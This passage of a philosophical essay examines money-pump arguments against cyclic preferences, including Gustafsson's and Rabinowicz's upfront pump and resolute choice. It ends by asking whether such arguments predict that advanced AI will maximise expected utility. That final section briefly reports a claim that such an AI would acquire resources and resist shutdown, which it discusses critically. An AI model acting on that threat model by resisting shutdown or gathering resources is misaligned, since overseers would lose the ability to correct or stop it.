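Rabinowicz had found such a series in the autumn of 1997 and published it in 2000. In the standard pump, a refusal ends the offers, but Rabinowicz's exploiter is persistent. If Mr. S. refuses a trade, the department head repeats the offer in the next round. There are three rounds, with the usual trades of A for C, C for B, and B for A⁻.

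In the last round, Mr. S. accepts any trade he is offered, because he prefers what he would get and no more offers will follow. He knows this in the second round. If he holds C by then, trading leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so he trades. If he still holds A, trading leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he also trades. In the first round, accepting therefore leads to A⁻ and refusing leads to B, so he accepts. In each round, refusing would leave him one trade behind, with a job he likes less, so he makes all three trades and pays $25 for the job he started with.

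The weakness is that Mr. S. may have to predict his own behaviour after an irrational choice, when he may have little reason to trust himself. To decide in the first round, he compares what he would do after accepting with what he would do after refusing, and one of those moves may be irrational. Gustafsson shows how this can block the pump. Suppose Mr. S. expects that if he accepted the first trade, he would then blunder and end up with C. He should refuse, because refusing leads to B, which he prefers. Accepting is then irrational, so the blunder he predicts would happen only after an irrational choice. Assuming that he starts out rational therefore doesn't rule out this prediction.

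### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and letting an acceptance, not a refusal, end them. Mr. S. holds A, the full professorship at $5,000, and the department head tells him about all three offers at the start:

1. He may pay $25 to keep A and hear no more offers, which gives him A⁻.
2. If he refuses, he may trade A for B, the associate professorship at $5,500.
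3. If he refuses again, he may trade A for C, the assistant professorship at $6,000.

If he refuses all three, he keeps A for free. He reasons backwards from the last offer:

| Offer | Accepting gives him | Refusing leads to | He chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | C |
| Second | B | C | B |
| First | A⁻ | B | A⁻ |

So he pays the department head $25 to go away. The same design works for a cycle of any length. He can also lose far more than $25 if a one-cent difference in price never changes his preferences, however much he is already paying. The exploiter can then plan a sequence of about 100 million offers, each one cent higher than the next, starting at $1,000,000.02.

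The proof assumes only that, at any point Mr. S. can reach without an irrational choice, he is rational and trusts himself to be rational at other such points. Suppose he can rationally refuse the first offer. Then he is still rational when the second arrives. If he could rationally refuse that one too, he would take C at the third offer, and he would know this at the second. But he prefers B to C, so refusing B would be irrational, and he would accept it. He would know this at the first offer, so refusing that offer would mean turning down A⁻ to get B, although he prefers A⁻. Refusing the first offer is therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

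The proof never depends on what Mr. S. would do after a mistake. Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the offers, so he knows exactly what paying the $25 will bring. He needs to predict his later choices only if he supposes that refusing was rational. With repeated offers, the recommended first move leads to more choices, and nobody can work out the final outcome of that move without first assuming that it is rational.

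One might object that A was never really available, because Mr. S. cannot make his later self turn down C. Gustafsson accepts that paying the $25 seems rational given these preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why Mr. S. cannot count on himself to keep A.

A more cautious Mr. S. might use a policy called self-regulation, which forbids any avoidable move that may lead to something he would not have picked from the full list of outcomes. If he follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule, he would not pick A⁻ from that list, so he refuses the first offer. Gustafsson mainly answers that the proof still shows this refusal to be irrational. He also builds a pump that self-regulation cannot stop. Adapted to Mr. S., it might start with a lottery ticket that gives him each of the three jobs with equal probability. He may pay $25 to keep the ticket with no further offers. If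 he refuses, the department head waits for the draw and then offers him, for $50, whichever job he prefers to the one he drew. He would accept in every case, so refusing leaves him with the same lottery and $50 less. Both first moves now lead to something he would not have picked, and paying $25 costs him less.

Other writers have tried to do without backward induction. In a pump by Tom Dougherty, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C and prefers to make each trade whatever it does at the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that this requires goods that come in units, and an agent whose preference for an extra unit doesn't depend on how many it already has. The pump doesn't fit the case of Mr. S., for example, because he couldn't realistically hold three professorships at once. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also object that an early choice could affect how rationally the agent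 chooses later.

### Shortsighted agents and agents without cycles

The Upfront Money Pump works because Mr. S. looks ahead. If he treated each offer as his last, he would refuse to pay $25 for nothing, refuse B because he prefers A, and then take C for free. The standard pump is the one that works on a shortsighted agent, so an exploiter has to know whether Mr. S. looks ahead before choosing a pump.

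Gustafsson's "A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated" addresses this gap, as its title indicates. It appeared in the April 2025 issue of *Mind*. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces its drawing of an impossible staircase on which A is above B, B above C, and C above A. Myopic agents treat each choice as their last. Naive agents pick a plan that leads to an outcome worth choosing, without asking whether they will stick to it. Minimally sophisticated agents use foresight but need not assume that they would choose rationally after an irrational choice.

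Some writers still raise the foresight objection despite the pumps that answer it. In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) restates the upfront pump in words of one syllable. He remarks in a note that the point "has not quite caught on yet" and cites books from 2020 and 2022 as examples.

Sequences of choices can also count against preferences that contain no cycle. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, consider someone who prefers to bet on things whose chances she knows. She would rather bet on a coin landing heads than on extraterrestrial life existing, and on tails than on there being no such life. Suppose she will learn whether the coin matches the facts about life, meaning that either it lands heads and there is life, or it lands tails and there is none.

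If they match, the heads bet and the life bet pay in exactly the same cases, so she no longer prefers either. If they don't match, she may also stop preferring the heads bet to the life bet, in which case her original preference for heads disappears whatever she learns. But without a match, the heads bet pays exactly when the no-life bet does, and the life bet pays exactly when the tails bet does. So if she still prefers the heads bet to the life bet, she must also prefer the no-life bet to the tails bet, and her other preference disappears whatever she learns.

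Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone who can foresee such a change is vulnerable to a money pump. Their argument assumes no more about later rationality than the upfront pump does. The single-choice argument does not apply to this person, because her preferences are complete and transitive.

### Can Mr. S. stick to a plan?

In the upfront pump, Mr. S. could keep A without paying if he planned to refuse every offer and carried out the plan. The difficulty is that at the third offer he prefers C, though he has planned to keep A. Gustafsson's 2022 book distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute agent gets past such a point, three of which cover most of the possibilities, and rejects all six.

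On one account, Mr. S. acts against his preference, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. A defender might say that the plan serves Mr. S.'s ends, since it gets him A instead of A⁻. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan but is no longer a reason to complete it, because by the third offer the alternative to A is C, which Mr. S. prefers to A.

On another account, adopting the plan changes his preferences so that he no longer wants C, which amounts to giving up the cycle. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences would be an extra option at the start, which the department head's set-up doesn't include. Anyone who adds this option can also attach a cost to it. If the cost is high enough, Mr. S. would reject the option based on his original preferences and face the original pump again.

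Finally, Mr. S. might care about the plan itself. He prefers C to A, but he would rather keep A and his resolution than break the resolution by taking C. Gustafsson answers that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it. He says much the same about a person who wants, for its own sake, not to fall for a money pump. By the time she could act on that wish, she has usually lost the chance to keep A for free, and she should treat that loss as a sunk cost.

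This last answer is the easiest to resist. Gustafsson acknowledges that it restricts what a person may rationally care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Many people seem to value keeping their resolutions, and they aren't obviously mistaken. The appeal to sunk costs is also strained at the first upfront offer, when Mr. S. hasn't yet lost anything. Gustafsson thinks Mr. S. can already foresee that he won't keep A and should treat it as already lost. But the Principle of Unexploitability rules out the $25 payment because he could still have kept A.

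Rabinowicz holds the milder view that a resolute agent escapes the pump but rationality does not require anyone to be resolute. This view may be too weak to support Gustafsson's argument. Premise 4 condemns preferences only if they force a person to choose irrationally, and Mr. S.'s preferences don't do that if he may rationally stick to his plan. Gustafsson's argument therefore requires the stronger claim that sticking to the plan would be irrational.

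Rabinowicz doubts that a successful pump proves irrationality. He supports this doubt by comparing the victim to a man who has reason to expect a brainwashing that will leave him too sceptical about some claim. The man is sensible not to adjust his present degree of belief to match the one he expects to have, yet a bookmaker can exploit the mismatch with bets, made before and after the brainwashing, that together guarantee a loss. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether a successful pump proves irrationality.

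### From rationality to predictions about AI

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. They start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. The theorem shows that one can describe an agent as doing this if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

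- **Completeness:** it ranks every pair of options.
- **Transitivity:** its rankings carry over from pair to pair.
- **Independence:** mixing the same chance of some third option into two others doesn't change which it prefers.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

According to this argument, an agent that violates an axiom will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return. A sufficiently capable AI would not do that, so it will maximise expected utility. Many of these writers add that such an AI would tend to acquire resources and resist attempts to shut it down.

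Gustafsson's book offers money pumps for the first three axioms and something close to one for continuity. He concludes that rationality requires these axioms, which is different from predicting that advanced AI will satisfy them. Under premise 4, a single possible situation, however unlikely, is enough to show that a set of preferences is irrational. For the prediction to hold, such situations have to come up, the losses have to matter, and something (training, the developers, or the AI itself) has to respond by removing the faulty preferences and not in some other way. Gustafsson writes that his argument against cycles "does not aim to show that having acyclic preferences is useful".

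Even a sound argument against cyclic preferences wouldn't show that preferences must be complete. Someone who ranks neither an apple nor an orange at least as high as the other has incomplete preferences but no cycle. Suppose she can take the apple now or move on to a choice between the orange and the same apple minus a dollar. If she doesn't rank the orange against the apple minus a dollar either, she may end up with the apple minus a dollar, but she doesn't have to. She can avoid this by never choosing something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she foresees her options, this rule never makes her act against a preference.

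Gustafsson considers a similar policy and objects that departing from it at the last choice would not be irrational. That may be enough for his purposes, but it does little to help predict what an AI will do, because an AI that follows such a policy avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires it to. His arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, although his argument for acyclicity does not.

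An agent with cyclic preferences might use a similar trick. Dalcy, who opened the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If he foresees a money pump, he can rule out the endings in which he has lost money and stick to a plan that leads to one of the others. Without defending cyclic preferences, Dalcy objects that Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.

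"Memoryless" is too strong a word, since Mr. S. can remember every offer he refused. Under the principle, lost opportunities just don't affect what he should do next. The objection still has force against a prediction, because engineers could build an AI that keeps track of what it has turned down. But an agent with cyclic preferences has to give up more to use this trick than the person with the apple and the orange does. In the upfront pump, Mr. S. can avoid A⁻ only by acting against at least one of his preferences, for example by refusing C when he holds A.

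In the same discussion, one participant agrees that the assumption is unrealistic and says expected utility theory survives because nobody has produced a richer theory that everyone accepts. Another defends acyclic preferences as the more useful tool for describing systems that try to achieve things in the world, and treats the agent without memory as a toy case. A third replies that a system might care about whole courses of events and still count as trying to achieve things, although the money-pump conclusions would then be far less interesting. Someone else suggests that an agent who likes going in circles has a preference about the process rather than the end state.

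Together, the last two replies considerably weaken the prediction. If an AI reliably turns down the trade that would complete a pump, we can describe it as preferring the whole history in which it does so, and its preferences are then not cyclic. But almost any behaviour fits acyclic preferences described this way, so we can predict little about what an AI will do from knowing that its preferences are acyclic. Gustafsson rules out this redescription by limiting what it is rational to care about. That limit doesn't apply to training, which could produce a system that cares about its past choices for their own sake.

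Some considerations favour the prediction. Gustafsson's agents know every offer in advance, but real systems often will not, so the simplest pump may work on them. A developer who penalises the losses could also train away the cyclic preferences without caring whether they were irrational. But a system that forecasts well could avoid most pumps, and losing $25 occasionally may matter little compared with giving up preferences it has reason to keep.

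The single-choice argument gives even less ground for predicting whether an AI will keep cyclic preferences than a series of trades does, because only the trades can lose it money. This is an inference from how the argument works, and Gustafsson does not discuss it. Mr. S. loses no money when he signs one of three contracts. Training changes a system in response to how its behaviour scores, and a penalty for wasted money would not apply to an AI in his position. The developer might happen to score A above B and B above C, which could remove the cycle. But the change would come from the developer's ranking, and the same scoring would work equally well on an AI with acyclic preferences that differed from the developer's.
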